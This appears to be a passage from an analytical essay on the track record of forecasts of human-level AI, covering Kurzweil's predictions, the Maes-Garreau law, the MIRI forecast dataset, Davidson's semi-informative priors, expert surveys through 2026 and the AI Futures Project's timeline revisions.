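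Forecasters on the site Metaculus now favour Kurzweil. Barnett (2020) asked them about this bet in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and by October 2025 the 525 participants put the chance of a pass at 85%. Kurzweil regards the test as a late sign of machine intelligence. He wrote in 2024 that a program will have to hide abilities far beyond those of people to pass, because a computer that could solve any mathematical problem instantly would give itself away.

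### The nearer forecasts as evidence for 2029

Kurzweil's past mistakes are a good reason to distrust his confidence in the 2029 date, but they show very little about whether a computer can hold a two-hour conversation. The volunteers gave him 30 to 42% for predictions ten years ahead and 24% for twenty, so a prediction thirty years ahead should presumably do worse. However, many of the predictions they marked were about telephones, clothing, medicine and virtual touch.

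The predictions on which he based the date are more relevant. Personal computers are reaching his figure for the brain about a decade late. Neuroscientists are nowhere near a working model of every brain region. On the other hand, he predicted in 1999 that massively parallel neural networks would do most of the world's computing by 2019, at a time when many AI researchers preferred other methods. He was too early about the share of computing, but he chose the right technology. (He paired it with genetic algorithms, which imitate natural selection and have mattered much less.)

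If a computer wins the bet for Kurzweil by the end of 2029, he will have been right about the date even though two of the steps leading to it were late. Companies spent billions of dollars on data centres before $1,000 could buy a brain's worth of computing, and they trained their programs on human writing instead of copying the brain. A win would be strong evidence that he judged the pace of AI better than most of his critics, but much weaker evidence for the calculation that produced 2045.

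## 2007 to 2021: counting the forecasts and testing for patterns

Simon, Vinge and Kurzweil may not be typical forecasters, because people repeat bold or failed forecasts and forget cautious ones. From 2007 onwards, several writers and researchers collected as many dated forecasts as they could find and looked for habits that might explain the dates. They suspected that forecasters choose dates within their own lifetimes, or that they always put human-level AI about twenty years away. Either habit would mean that the dates depend more on who made the forecast and when than on the prospects for AI.

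### The Maes-Garreau law

In 1993, Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab gave a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". Some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, Maes found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted this technology, compared each predicted date with the year the person would turn seventy, and saw that the years matched every time. Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data.

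The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2007), in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, tried something similar with predictions of the Singularity. He named a law after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same hope in people he wrote about. The law is that most favourable predictions about future technology will fall within the lifetime of the person making them. Kelly's evidence was thin, because the Singularity was due before the forecaster's death in only half of his cases, even assuming that everybody would live to 100.

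Kelly's law is also much weaker than the pattern Maes reported, because it covers any date before the forecaster's death, while she found dates close to the end of a normal life. Kurzweil turned seventy in 2018 and will be 97 in 2045, his date for the Singularity. That date fits Kelly's law if he lives to 100, but it is 27 years too late for Maes's pattern. A thirty-year-old forecaster could satisfy Kelly's law with almost any date in the next fifty years, so a useful test has to check whether the dates cluster near the end of life.

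### Reducing 95 forecasts to single years

A proper test needed more forecasts. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature for the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, and found 257 predictions about AI, including claims that it was impossible. Armstrong and Sotala judged that 95 of them gave a date for human-level AI, and this collection became the original MIRI dataset.

Few of the 95 forecasts included a clear probability, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, Armstrong used the midpoint, rounded down. If a forecaster gave a year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving, he used that year, and for a group of experts he used the median answer. Some people had given a date only for a less capable machine or for a superhuman one. He left those dates unadjusted because the two kinds were few and roughly equal in number.

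These rules can give very different results for one forecast. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 becomes 2017, which is 24 years after he wrote. His phrase "within thirty years" becomes 2023 if read as an end date, or 2008 if read as a range starting immediately. Armstrong read extracts from the papers to settle such cases, and acknowledged that these were judgement calls. McCarthy's "five to 500 years", which is not in the dataset, would have become 2229, although he was not specifically predicting AI for the twenty-third century.

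Armstrong and Sotala could estimate how long the forecaster would live for 55 of the forecasts. Twelve of these, or 22%, gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death. An earlier count in Armstrong's blog post *AI timeline predictions* (2012) had found six out of 37, or 16%. Chance might produce about the same share as the 22% in the later count. If lifespan had no influence and the gaps between the predicted date and the expected death were spread evenly over fifty years, 20% of the forecasts would fall within the ten-year window.

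AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a different test on an edited version of the collection. If people predicted that AI would arrive near the end of their own lives, older people would give shorter forecasts than younger people. The correlation between age and forecast length was −0.017, where −1 would match the law perfectly and 0 means no relation. A few extremely long forecasts could hide a weak relation, but a strong tendency should have shown up in at least one of the tests.

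AI Impacts suggests that Maes may still have been right about her own subject, copying a mind into a computer. This might save a person from death, so people have a reason to hope it comes before they die. Human-level AI would not save them by itself. Wishful thinking could also affect predicted dates for AI in other ways, and AI Impacts proposes checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner.

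### The cluster around twenty years

The data gave more support to the other suspicion, that forecasters tend to put human-level AI about twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala labelled 62 of the forecasts "expert" and 33 "non-expert". Human-level AI was predicted to be 16 to 25 years ahead in 21 of the expert forecasts (34%) and 13 of the non-expert forecasts (39%). They mention a popular explanation, that a date about twenty years away makes a researcher's work seem relevant but cannot be proved wrong during their career.

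The explanation fits a 60-year-old researcher, who will probably have retired in 20 years, better than a 35-year-old, who will still be working at 55. About two-thirds of the forecasts also lie outside the cluster, so it is less striking than it sounds. Armstrong's blog post shows that he began with the stereotype that AI is always 20 to 30 years away, then saw that a range of 15 to 25 years fit the data better. Almost any set of forecasts has a most popular decade, so finding one is much weaker evidence than confirming a range chosen in advance.

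AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* acknowledges weak evidence that forecasters tend to say about twenty years, but finds little evidence that a bias causes this. In 2026, Sarma and colleagues still wrote of a "persistent 15-to-25-year horizon bias" among experts, and attributed its discovery to early expert surveys. But the work they cite relied mostly on public statements, which are a poorer guide than surveys to what experts in general believed.

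### The mistake about experts

Armstrong and Sotala's most damaging finding was that experts and non-experts gave nearly the same forecasts, so there seemed to be little reason to ask an expert.

In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts showed that this finding probably came from a misread spreadsheet. The published data had no column for who was an expert, only one for how each forecaster had reached the date, with eight possible entries such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". The label "expert authority" was on 62 forecasts, the same number as the supposed experts. Sotala thought this must be what had happened, and he and Armstrong accepted the correction.

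The label "expert authority" seems to have covered both forecasts in which an expert relied on intuition without giving further reasons and forecasts in which a non-expert relied on what experts thought. An AI researcher who gave an argument was therefore grouped with the non-experts. Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel, who both work on general AI, were among the non-experts, while Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the unreliable *Life* article about Shakey, was among the experts. Good, Moravec, Kurzweil, Brooks and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber each appeared in both groups, because the collection contained more than one forecast from each of them.

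Armstrong then counted again using AI Impacts' classification of forecasters, which separates researchers who work specifically on general AI (AGI researchers) from other AI researchers.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All groups | 36% | 22% |

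The groups clearly differ, but each contains few forecasts. The percentages are consistent with totals of 13, 15, 22 and 8 forecasts. If so, the figure for "others" in the first column represents a single forecast. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse" but still thought that every group except "others" tended to favour dates 10 to 25 years ahead.

The recount does not show that AGI researchers know more, because their optimism may have led them to the field. People are more likely to spend a career on general AI if they already believe it is achievable soon. AI Impacts calls this selection bias from optimistic experts. It thinks the effect is larger for AGI researchers than for other AI researchers, and roughly estimates that it makes median predicted dates two decades earlier.

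The spreadsheet error does not affect Armstrong and Sotala's other reasons for distrusting experts. Research on expert judgement has found that people predict best when they repeat a task and soon learn whether they were right. Someone forecasting the first human-level AI gets no such practice. The experts' predictions also often differed by fifty years, so many of them had to be badly wrong.

AI Impacts agrees about the individual forecasts but points out that the whole set could still be informative, just as the average of many poor guesses can be better than most of them. It also notes that experts predict some things very well, such as the existence of the Higgs boson, but it has not investigated whether AI is a subject they predict badly.

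### The edited collection

AI Impacts also revised the collection. According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, it removed duplicates, survey results, predictions that did not seem to be about general AI, and repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years. It also dropped some data that looked biased and added forecasts that Wang and Potter had missed. These changes reduced the collection from 95 entries to 65.

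They also replaced Armstrong's single year with up to two. The first was the earliest year by which a person's statement implied that human-level AI was more likely than not. The second was the latest year by which it implied that human-level AI was less likely than not. Someone who says only "not by 2080" supplies only the second. Armstrong's rules could treat "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" as forecasts fifty years apart, and the new method avoids this. However, a person who says that AI will obviously exist by the year 3000 is recorded as forecasting 3000, even if they expect it far sooner.

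The median date on the first of these measures was 2037, and the median forecast distance was 30 years. The average date was 2067, but a few extreme answers can shift an average much more than a median.

The number of years forecasters expected until human-level AI changed little over time. AI Impacts compared forecasts made before 2000 with later ones by calculating the share of each group that put human-level AI within ten years, within twenty years and so on. The two shares differed by at most about 15 percentage points, which could easily happen by chance.

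The exception was the six forecasts from before 1980, which were all for less than thirty years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability of all six doing so would be (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%. Early public forecasts were therefore probably more optimistic than later ones. But the respondents to Michie's much larger survey were far more cautious, so early opinion in general may not have been more optimistic.

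### Whose forecasts people recorded

Most of the 65 forecasts come from a few circles. Muehlhauser sorted them into four categories:

| Category | Forecasts |
|---|---|
| Early AI scientists, before 1971 | 5 |
| Futurists who formed a close group in the 1990s | 18 |
| People whom the writer Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012 | 23 |
| Other | 29 |

These counts add up to 75, not 65. The "29" may be a typo for 19, because Muehlhauser wrote that the first three categories make up about 70% of the collection, and their 46 forecasts are 71% of 65.

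The 1990s futurists discussed the Singularity on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat, or knew people who did. One list member, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded MIRI, which paid for the collection. MIRI also created the website LessWrong, which published most of Kruel's interviews. His interviewees were more varied and included the mathematician Timothy Gowers and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, but they all answered much the same questions within about a year. Muehlhauser suspects that people with contacts in machine learning would have found a fairly different set of forecasts.

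This weakens the finding that forecasts have stayed the same over time. Most of the 65 forecasts were made within twenty years of each other, and friends who share ideas are likely to predict similar dates. The comparison of forecasts from before and after 2000 may largely show that one community did not change its mind.

Even a thorough search would miss people who never published a date. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes several reasons why short forecasts are more likely to reach print. People who expect human-level AI in ten years have more reason to say so than people who expect it in a century, and publishers can sell urgent news. Extremely long forecasts can also be surprising enough to publish, but moderately long ones are neither surprising nor urgent.

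The way people choose their subjects can have the same effect. AI Impacts imagines ten authors who each write a book about the year 2050 and each expect human-level AI in a different decade of the century. The five who expect it before 2050 will describe it, but the other five have no reason to mention it. The forecasts collected from these books will have a median in the 2020s, although the median for all ten authors is about 2050.

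People who collect forecasts can also introduce bias. The original dataset recorded the bet between Kapor and Kurzweil as a forecast by Kurzweil, but recorded none by Kapor, who had bet the same amount on the opposite result. Another source had apparently asked a group whether AI would come within seventy years, much later or never. The dataset recorded the "within seventy years" answers as seventy-year forecasts and left out the rest. If the question had said forty years, the dataset would have contained forty-year forecasts.

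The collection similarly left out claims that AI was impossible. Armstrong noticed that none of its forecasts from before the 1990s put AI more than fifty years away, and explained that early pessimists tended to call AI impossible, which gives no date to record.

Surveys are less affected by these problems because people answer whether or not they have something exciting to report. To estimate the size of the bias, AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar kinds of people. In the four cases where it could calculate a difference between medians, the survey median was later by 7, 11 and 23 years in three and earlier by 2 years in the fourth. The other three surveys fell within the range of the public statements. The resulting estimate, a bias of up to about a decade, is very rough because the groups did not match closely. A bias of that size is also too small to explain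 why Simon or Minsky was wrong.

### Forecasts that have not had time to fail

By 2012, 15 of the 95 forecasts had failed. Armstrong and Sotala plotted how many years ahead each failed forecast had placed human-level AI, and the graph looked much like the one for all the forecasts. They concluded that recent forecasters might well be making the same mistakes as those already proved wrong.

AI Impacts objects that censoring makes this comparison misleading. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts human-level AI in ten years, another in twenty and another in thirty. By the end of 2010 it has not arrived.

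| Made in | Ten-year forecast | Twenty-year forecast | Thirty-year forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Failed in 1990 | Failed in 2000 | Failed in 2010 |
| 1990 | Failed in 2000 | Failed in 2010 | Due in 2020 |
| 2000 | Failed in 2010 | Due in 2020 | Due in 2030 |

The nine forecasts average 20 years. The six that have failed average (3 × 10 + 2 × 20 + 1 × 30) ÷ 6 = 16.7 years. People gave the same answers each time, but the failed forecasts are shorter on average because short forecasts come due first.

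So if forecasters never change, the failed forecasts should differ from the whole set. For the two to match in this example, a new group in 2010 would have to forecast ten years six times, twenty years three times and thirty years not at all. The full set would then contain nine ten-year forecasts, six twenty-year ones and three thirty-year ones, the same proportions as the failures. A close match would therefore suggest that recent forecasters were more optimistic than their predecessors, not that they were repeating their predecessors' forecasts.

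Censoring would have little effect if the forecasts were much shorter than the time between them. If groups of ten-, twenty- and thirty-year forecasts were made a century apart, every group except the latest would have failed entirely. In the MIRI dataset, both the forecasts and the gaps between them are around twenty years, so censoring matters, but fifteen failures are too few to measure its effect. Even in the simple example, the average of fifteen failed forecasts would often be off by two years by chance, and the difference to detect is only 3.3 years. AI Impacts' comparison of forecasts from before and after 2000 is better evidence that the distances stayed much the same.

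Censoring also makes the failure rate look worse than it is. Until human-level AI arrives, every forecast that comes due must fail, and nobody can show that a forecast was too late. By 2012, fifteen forecasts had come due and all had failed. If human-level AI had arrived in 2013, every forecast for a later date would have been too late, including most of the expert ones.

### Whether a constant distance shows ignorance

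Charles Platt complained that enthusiasts had been promising AI for thirty years. His complaint has since become "Platt's law", the half-joking rule that any forecast will put powerful AI thirty years away. In 2021 Yudkowsky used the rule against Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, who had estimated a date from the computing power of the brain. Her colleague Holden Karnofsky replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of Yudkowsky's critique addressed assumptions her report did not make.

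The suspicion behind Platt's law is reasonable. If forecasters were learning about AI, the wait they predict should get shorter as the years pass. A wait that stays the same length suggests they are not using any information about the world.

But a well-informed forecaster can also give the same distance every year. Suppose human-level AI depends on a discovery that has the same chance *p* of happening in any year. The median wait is thirty years if there is an even chance of thirty years passing without it:

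(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.5, so *p* = 1 − 0.5^(1/30) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3% a year.

If ten or even fifty years pass without the discovery, the chance for each later year is still 2.3%, so the median is still thirty years away. Similarly, caesium-137 has a half-life of about thirty years, so an atom that hasn't yet decayed has a 50% chance of decaying in the next thirty years, however long it has already lasted. A physicist could correctly repeat that estimate every year until the atom decayed. AI Impacts makes the general point that some reasonable beliefs about when AI will arrive look the same after time has passed.

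This defence works only if the forecaster is sure of the yearly chance. Someone who in 1956 thought 2.3% and 0.23% equally likely should have come to favour the lower rate as the years passed without success. Fifty-six years without success have a probability of about 27% at the higher rate and 88% at the lower one. By 2012 this person should have given the higher rate only a 24% chance, and their median forecast should have moved much further into the future.

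Forecasters could reasonably have kept predicting human-level AI in thirty years if good news offset the time that had passed. Computers became vastly more powerful over those years, for example, and a forecaster might have thought this brought human-level AI closer. AI Impacts therefore seems right to treat the constant distance as only weak evidence against the forecasters.

The typical distance between a forecast and its predicted date can stay the same across a collection even if no one postpones their date, because new people keep adding forecasts. Good and Moravec kept postponing their dates, but Vinge and Kurzweil did not. Kurzweil's date for the Turing test was thirty years away in 1999 and five years away in 2024.

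### Using the years of failure as evidence

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, worked out how much the years without human-level AI should change someone's expectations about when it will arrive. He asked what a person would reasonably believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and were told each year only how much effort was going into AI and whether anyone had succeeded. Success meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

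His starting point was a rule by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace for estimating the chance of an event from its past record. The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to what actually happened. After 64 years without success, from 1957 to 2020, the chance of success in the next year is 1 in 66. The chance of failure in each of the following 16 years is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or about 80%,

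which leaves a 20% chance of success by the end of 2036.

Laplace's rule starts from an absurd position, however. It gives researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a much lower first-year chance. He also allowed the number of imaginary successes to vary, because it controls how quickly the estimate falls. If the first-year chance is 1/*N*, with *v* imaginary successes, then after *n* years of failure the chance for the next year is

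1 ÷ (*N* + *n*/*v*).

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example in which the first-year chance is 1 in 100. If the forecaster starts with one imaginary success, a century of failure lowers the yearly chance to 1 in 200. If the forecaster starts with ten, it falls only to 1 in 110, because the forecaster was more confident in the initial rate. A forecaster who started with an unlimited number of imaginary successes would never lower the estimate, and would keep predicting "thirty years" however long the failures continued.

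Davidson preferred one imaginary success. With one, the median wait starts at *N* − 1 years and grows by one year for every year of failure. The table shows the results after the 64 years of failure for different first-year chances.

| First-year chance | Next-year chance at the end of 2020 | Median wait from then | Chance of success by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 in 66 | 65 years | 20% |
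| 1 in 21 | 1 in 85 | 84 years | 16% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 164 | 163 years | 9% |
| 1 in 300 | 1 in 364 | 363 years | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,064 | 1,063 years | 1% |

Someone who thought in 1956 that AI had an even chance of succeeding within twenty years, and so was almost as optimistic as Simon, would have started with a yearly chance of 1 in 21. By 2020 this person should have cut that chance to a quarter of its original value, while someone who started at 1 in 300 should have cut it by less than a fifth. The failures since 1956 are therefore strong evidence against the early optimists, but they should barely change the view of someone who always expected a long project. Davidson concluded that anyone who gives AI less than about a 5% chance of arriving by 2036 must have started out believing it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

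The answer depends mostly on the first-year chance, which nobody can observe. Davidson chose 1 in 300 after looking at other ambitious projects. He listed eleven technologies or discoveries that scientists had seriously pursued, and they took a median of 75 years. He also considered how often inventions transform the way people work. He called all these arguments "fairly weak" and thought anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 was plausible.

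Calendar years may also be a poor measure of effort. A year in which thousands of people work on AI should count for more than a year in which a few dozen do. Davidson tried counting each 1% increase in the total amount of research as one attempt, which raised the chance of human-level AI by 2036 from 4% to 8%. Counting each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI systems raised it to 15%. Both quantities were growing fast, so he expected a large share of all attempts to fall in the next few years. He combined the three methods, allowed a 10% initial chance that human-level AI is impossible, and arrived at about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. With other inputs that he considered reasonable, the chance by 2036 ranged from 1% to 18%.

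One objection is that a constant chance each year is unrealistic. If researchers have to complete several steps in order, success is almost impossible at first and becomes more likely later. Davidson tested such a model and found that after a few decades its yearly chance was within a factor of two of his own. Someone who does not know how many steps remain must allow that only one may be left.

More seriously, the method ignores what AI systems can do. Davidson excluded this evidence deliberately, to give people a starting point they could adjust. He thought the omission made his figures for the next few years too high, since the best systems of 2021 were far less capable than a person. It would make them too low once AI systems came close to human abilities, because the calculation counts every year before success as a complete failure, however much progress researchers made.

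## 2016 to 2026: expert surveys, and long-range forecasts in other fields

In the public forecasts in the MIRI dataset, human-level AI stayed about thirty years away for decades. In surveys of AI researchers since 2016, by contrast, respondents at first expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to take much longer than thirty years, and more recently they have expected it to take much less.

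AI Impacts has run four rounds of the best-known expert survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar survey from 2019. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the median dates from all four AI Impacts rounds. AI Impacts published the latest round in September 2026, 21 months after asking the questions.

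| Asked in | Survey | Respondents | Median year for HLMI | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2016 | AI Impacts | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| Late 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | 296 | 2060 | 41 |
| Summer 2022 | AI Impacts | About 740 | 2059 | 37 |
| October 2023 | AI Impacts | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | AI Impacts | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

From 2016 to 2022 the predicted date barely moved, so the wait shortened by about a year each year. Over the next two and a half years the date moved 17 years earlier and the wait halved. If Platt's law applied to these researchers, the wait would have stayed at about thirty years. Instead, it fell below thirty between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and kept falling.

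### Who answered

OpenAI released ChatGPT between those two surveys, which is the obvious explanation for the sudden change. But the medians can't show how many researchers changed their minds, because mostly different people answered each time; only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had also answered in 2016. AI Impacts invited authors from two machine-learning conferences to its first two rounds, and authors from six conferences and journals to the later ones. That might account for some of the drop between 2022 and 2023, though not for the further five-year drop between 2023 and 2024. The wording is unlikely to be responsible, since AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used nearly the same questions as before.

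Zhang and colleagues wrote to everyone who had answered in 2016 and could match 49 replies to earlier answers. This group's date moved from 2062 to 2076, so the wait they expected grew from 46 years to 57. The group is so small that the change could easily be due to chance, but it shows that an unchanged median for the field, like the one between 2016 and 2019, need not mean that individual forecasts stayed the same.

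Their main sample of 296 people was asked about an easier target than the AI Impacts respondents were. Machines had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, but did not have to do them more cheaply. The easier target should have led to an earlier date, but the two groups gave almost the same one. The 296 may have expected slower progress, or they may not have paid much attention to the definition.

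Most of the people invited did not reply. In the latest round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 answers (10%), then removed people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers now publish less in the venues the survey drew names from. Executives at those companies have publicly given much earlier dates, so a sample with more of their staff might well have produced a median before 2042.

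### How the answers become a single year

Some respondents give the probability of HLMI within three periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. Others give the number of years until that probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The two methods should agree, but Zhang and colleagues found that respondents who gave years forecast waits 57% shorter, or about 17 years when the other group forecast 40. The published median combines both groups' answers.

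The analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. AI Impacts averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. Zhang and colleagues used the median of the numbers that define each curve. When they applied their method to the 2016 answers, the date for HLMI changed only from 2061 to 2058. Other dates vary more. The 2016 survey's date for an AI that writes a *New York Times* bestseller is 2059 in their paper but 2046 in a table in the blogger Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*. The usual type of curve eventually rises to 100%, so it can't represent a respondent who thinks that HLMI may never arrive.

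### Two answers to nearly the same question

The surveys also ask when machines will be able to do every occupation, which they call the full automation of labour. Respondents give much later dates for this than for HLMI. Alexander gives the 2016 figure, Sarma and colleagues give those for 2022 and 2023, and Portfolio gives the latest.

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
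| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. The question's wording doesn't support this. Respondents were asked when, for any occupation, machines "could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply than people, which concerns only capability. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. Full automation in this sense can't come after HLMI, yet the median answers put it at least half a century later.

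The researchers who ran the survey are not sure why, according to Portfolio. One difference is that the automation question follows a series of questions about particular jobs. Someone who has just thought about those jobs in detail may find it harder to imagine a machine doing all of them. Alexander suspects that many respondents had never considered the matter and made up an answer on the spot, so small changes in wording had large effects.

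Quoting 2098 as the experts' forecast is therefore almost as justified as quoting 2042. The trend since 2022 is more reliable than either date because it appears in both forecasts. The expected wait roughly halved in each case, from 37 years to 18 for HLMI and from 142 years to 74 for full automation.

A newer but much smaller poll suggests that the expected wait has continued to shrink. Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in early October 2026, and the Romanian site Playtech reported the results in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the researchers, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five, which puts the median answer between 2029 and 2031.

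These answers are also hard to reconcile. Two-thirds of the researchers thought AGI existed or was at most five years away, but 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. If everyone answered both questions, at least 18% held both views, though some of them may expect a breakthrough soon.

### Panels and forecasting platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters, who have an unusually good record on short-range questions. Both groups give much later dates. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does arrive by then, even odds that it arrives by 2050. The median superforecaster gave even odds by 2047.

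The experts in effect gave AGI about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), so their even-odds year would be later than 2050 without the condition. They also used a demanding definition of AGI, which required AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

The panel's question is also unusual because it asks whether most panellists will *agree* that AGI exists. It is worded this way because somebody has to decide the result. Forecasts of other people's opinions are easy to misreport. An earlier survey asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events most resembled a scenario of rapid progress, and the average expert's answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% probability of the scenario, then corrected it after criticism, according to a comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. An expert who was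 certain that 23 panellists in 100 would choose the rapid scenario would answer 23%, even though she was also certain that most of the panel would reject it.

The panel's short-range and long-range answers don't match well either. The institute asked about the longest software task that an AI can complete with 80% success, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. This was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, a doubling about every seven months. At that pace AI would reach eight-hour tasks in autumn 2027, but the same experts' median date for eight hours was 2030. They may have expected progress to slow sharply, or they may have felt that a much longer task belonged several years away. The superforecasters said 2028, closer to what their own short-range forecast implied, and the public said 2037.

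Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts, neither of which a median shows.

Metaculus lets anyone forecast and gives more weight to people who have done well before. It has two long-running questions about when general AI will arrive. The easier one requires a single system to pass a college entrance exam, interpret ambiguous sentences, play a video game and pass a Turing test. The harder one adds expert-level questions, programming interviews and assembling a Lego set. In July 2026, Metaculus listed forecasts of August 2028 for the easier question and October 2032 for the harder one.

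The date for the easier question has moved later in the past few years, while researchers' dates for HLMI have moved earlier. One system has to meet every condition, including a formal Turing test that somebody must organise, so the later date need not mean that forecasters became more pessimistic about AI; it can move back even while AI improves quickly. Sarma and colleagues report that the typical wait on such questions fell from about fifty years to about five, so the recent change is small by comparison.

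### The AI Futures Project changes its mind

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, publishes a new estimate every few months. In April 2025 it released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. By the end of that year its dates had moved later. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier.

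In November the dates moved again, by much more. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly when a company would choose automated researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, had given only a 50% chance of the superhuman researcher before 2029.

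They changed their forecast mainly because of a report from METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). In their own model, the chance of such a large effect by November was less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings.

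If a model gave only a 4% chance to something that then happened, that is a good reason to doubt the model. The group kept the model, discarded the simulated futures that did not match METR's estimate, and got a median of February 2027 from the rest. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods mostly extend the same few months of acceleration, much of it measured at one company.

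METR's estimate was also very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. At the low end, AI would account for a speed-up of 1.3^0.8, or about 1.2, which would have surprised few people. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

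Mowshowitz thinks the group has gone too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can shift the date a lot. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam makes the more basic objection that forecasts of this kind rely on test tasks that a computer can mark, which are tidier than real work. He cites OpenAI's data on its staff's use of AI, in which the length of task its systems complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario implied. This evidence deserves considerable weight because it concerns work that people actually want done, but it covers only five months, which is a short period from which to predict the next five years.

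The group did move its dates later when the evidence was disappointing and earlier when it was not. But someone who had planned around its December 2025 forecast would have had to make new plans within a year.

### The nearer milestones

Nobody can yet check the surveys' dates for HLMI, but the same respondents predicted dates for 32 narrower achievements, and many of those dates have passed. In 2023 Alexander compared the median dates from the 2016 and 2022 surveys with what had happened, with judges helping on the doubtful cases.

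The 2016 respondents did well. Eleven of the milestones had been reached, six of them four or five years before the median predicted date, two in the predicted year, and three up to a year after it. Another five were overdue. Alexander counts six misses in each direction, although on a strict reading of his table eight were late, including the three that were reached within a year of the predicted date. The respondents had been 90% sure of only one milestone that failed to happen, which was beating the best human players at the video game *Angry Birds*.

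In 2022 AI Impacts asked the same questions again, and the answers were much less accurate. Nine milestones came earlier than the new median dates, and none came later. Eight of the nine fell outside the respondents' 90% range. Some had happened before the survey. A program had beaten leading poker professionals in 2019, for example, yet the median answer for winning the World Series of Poker was 2027. Respondents may have assumed that a survey would not ask about something already done. That doesn't explain their errors on the five milestones that ChatGPT reached three months after the survey, which they had expected to take between four and ten years.

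| Milestone | Median in 2016 survey | Median in 2022 survey | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win at World Series poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
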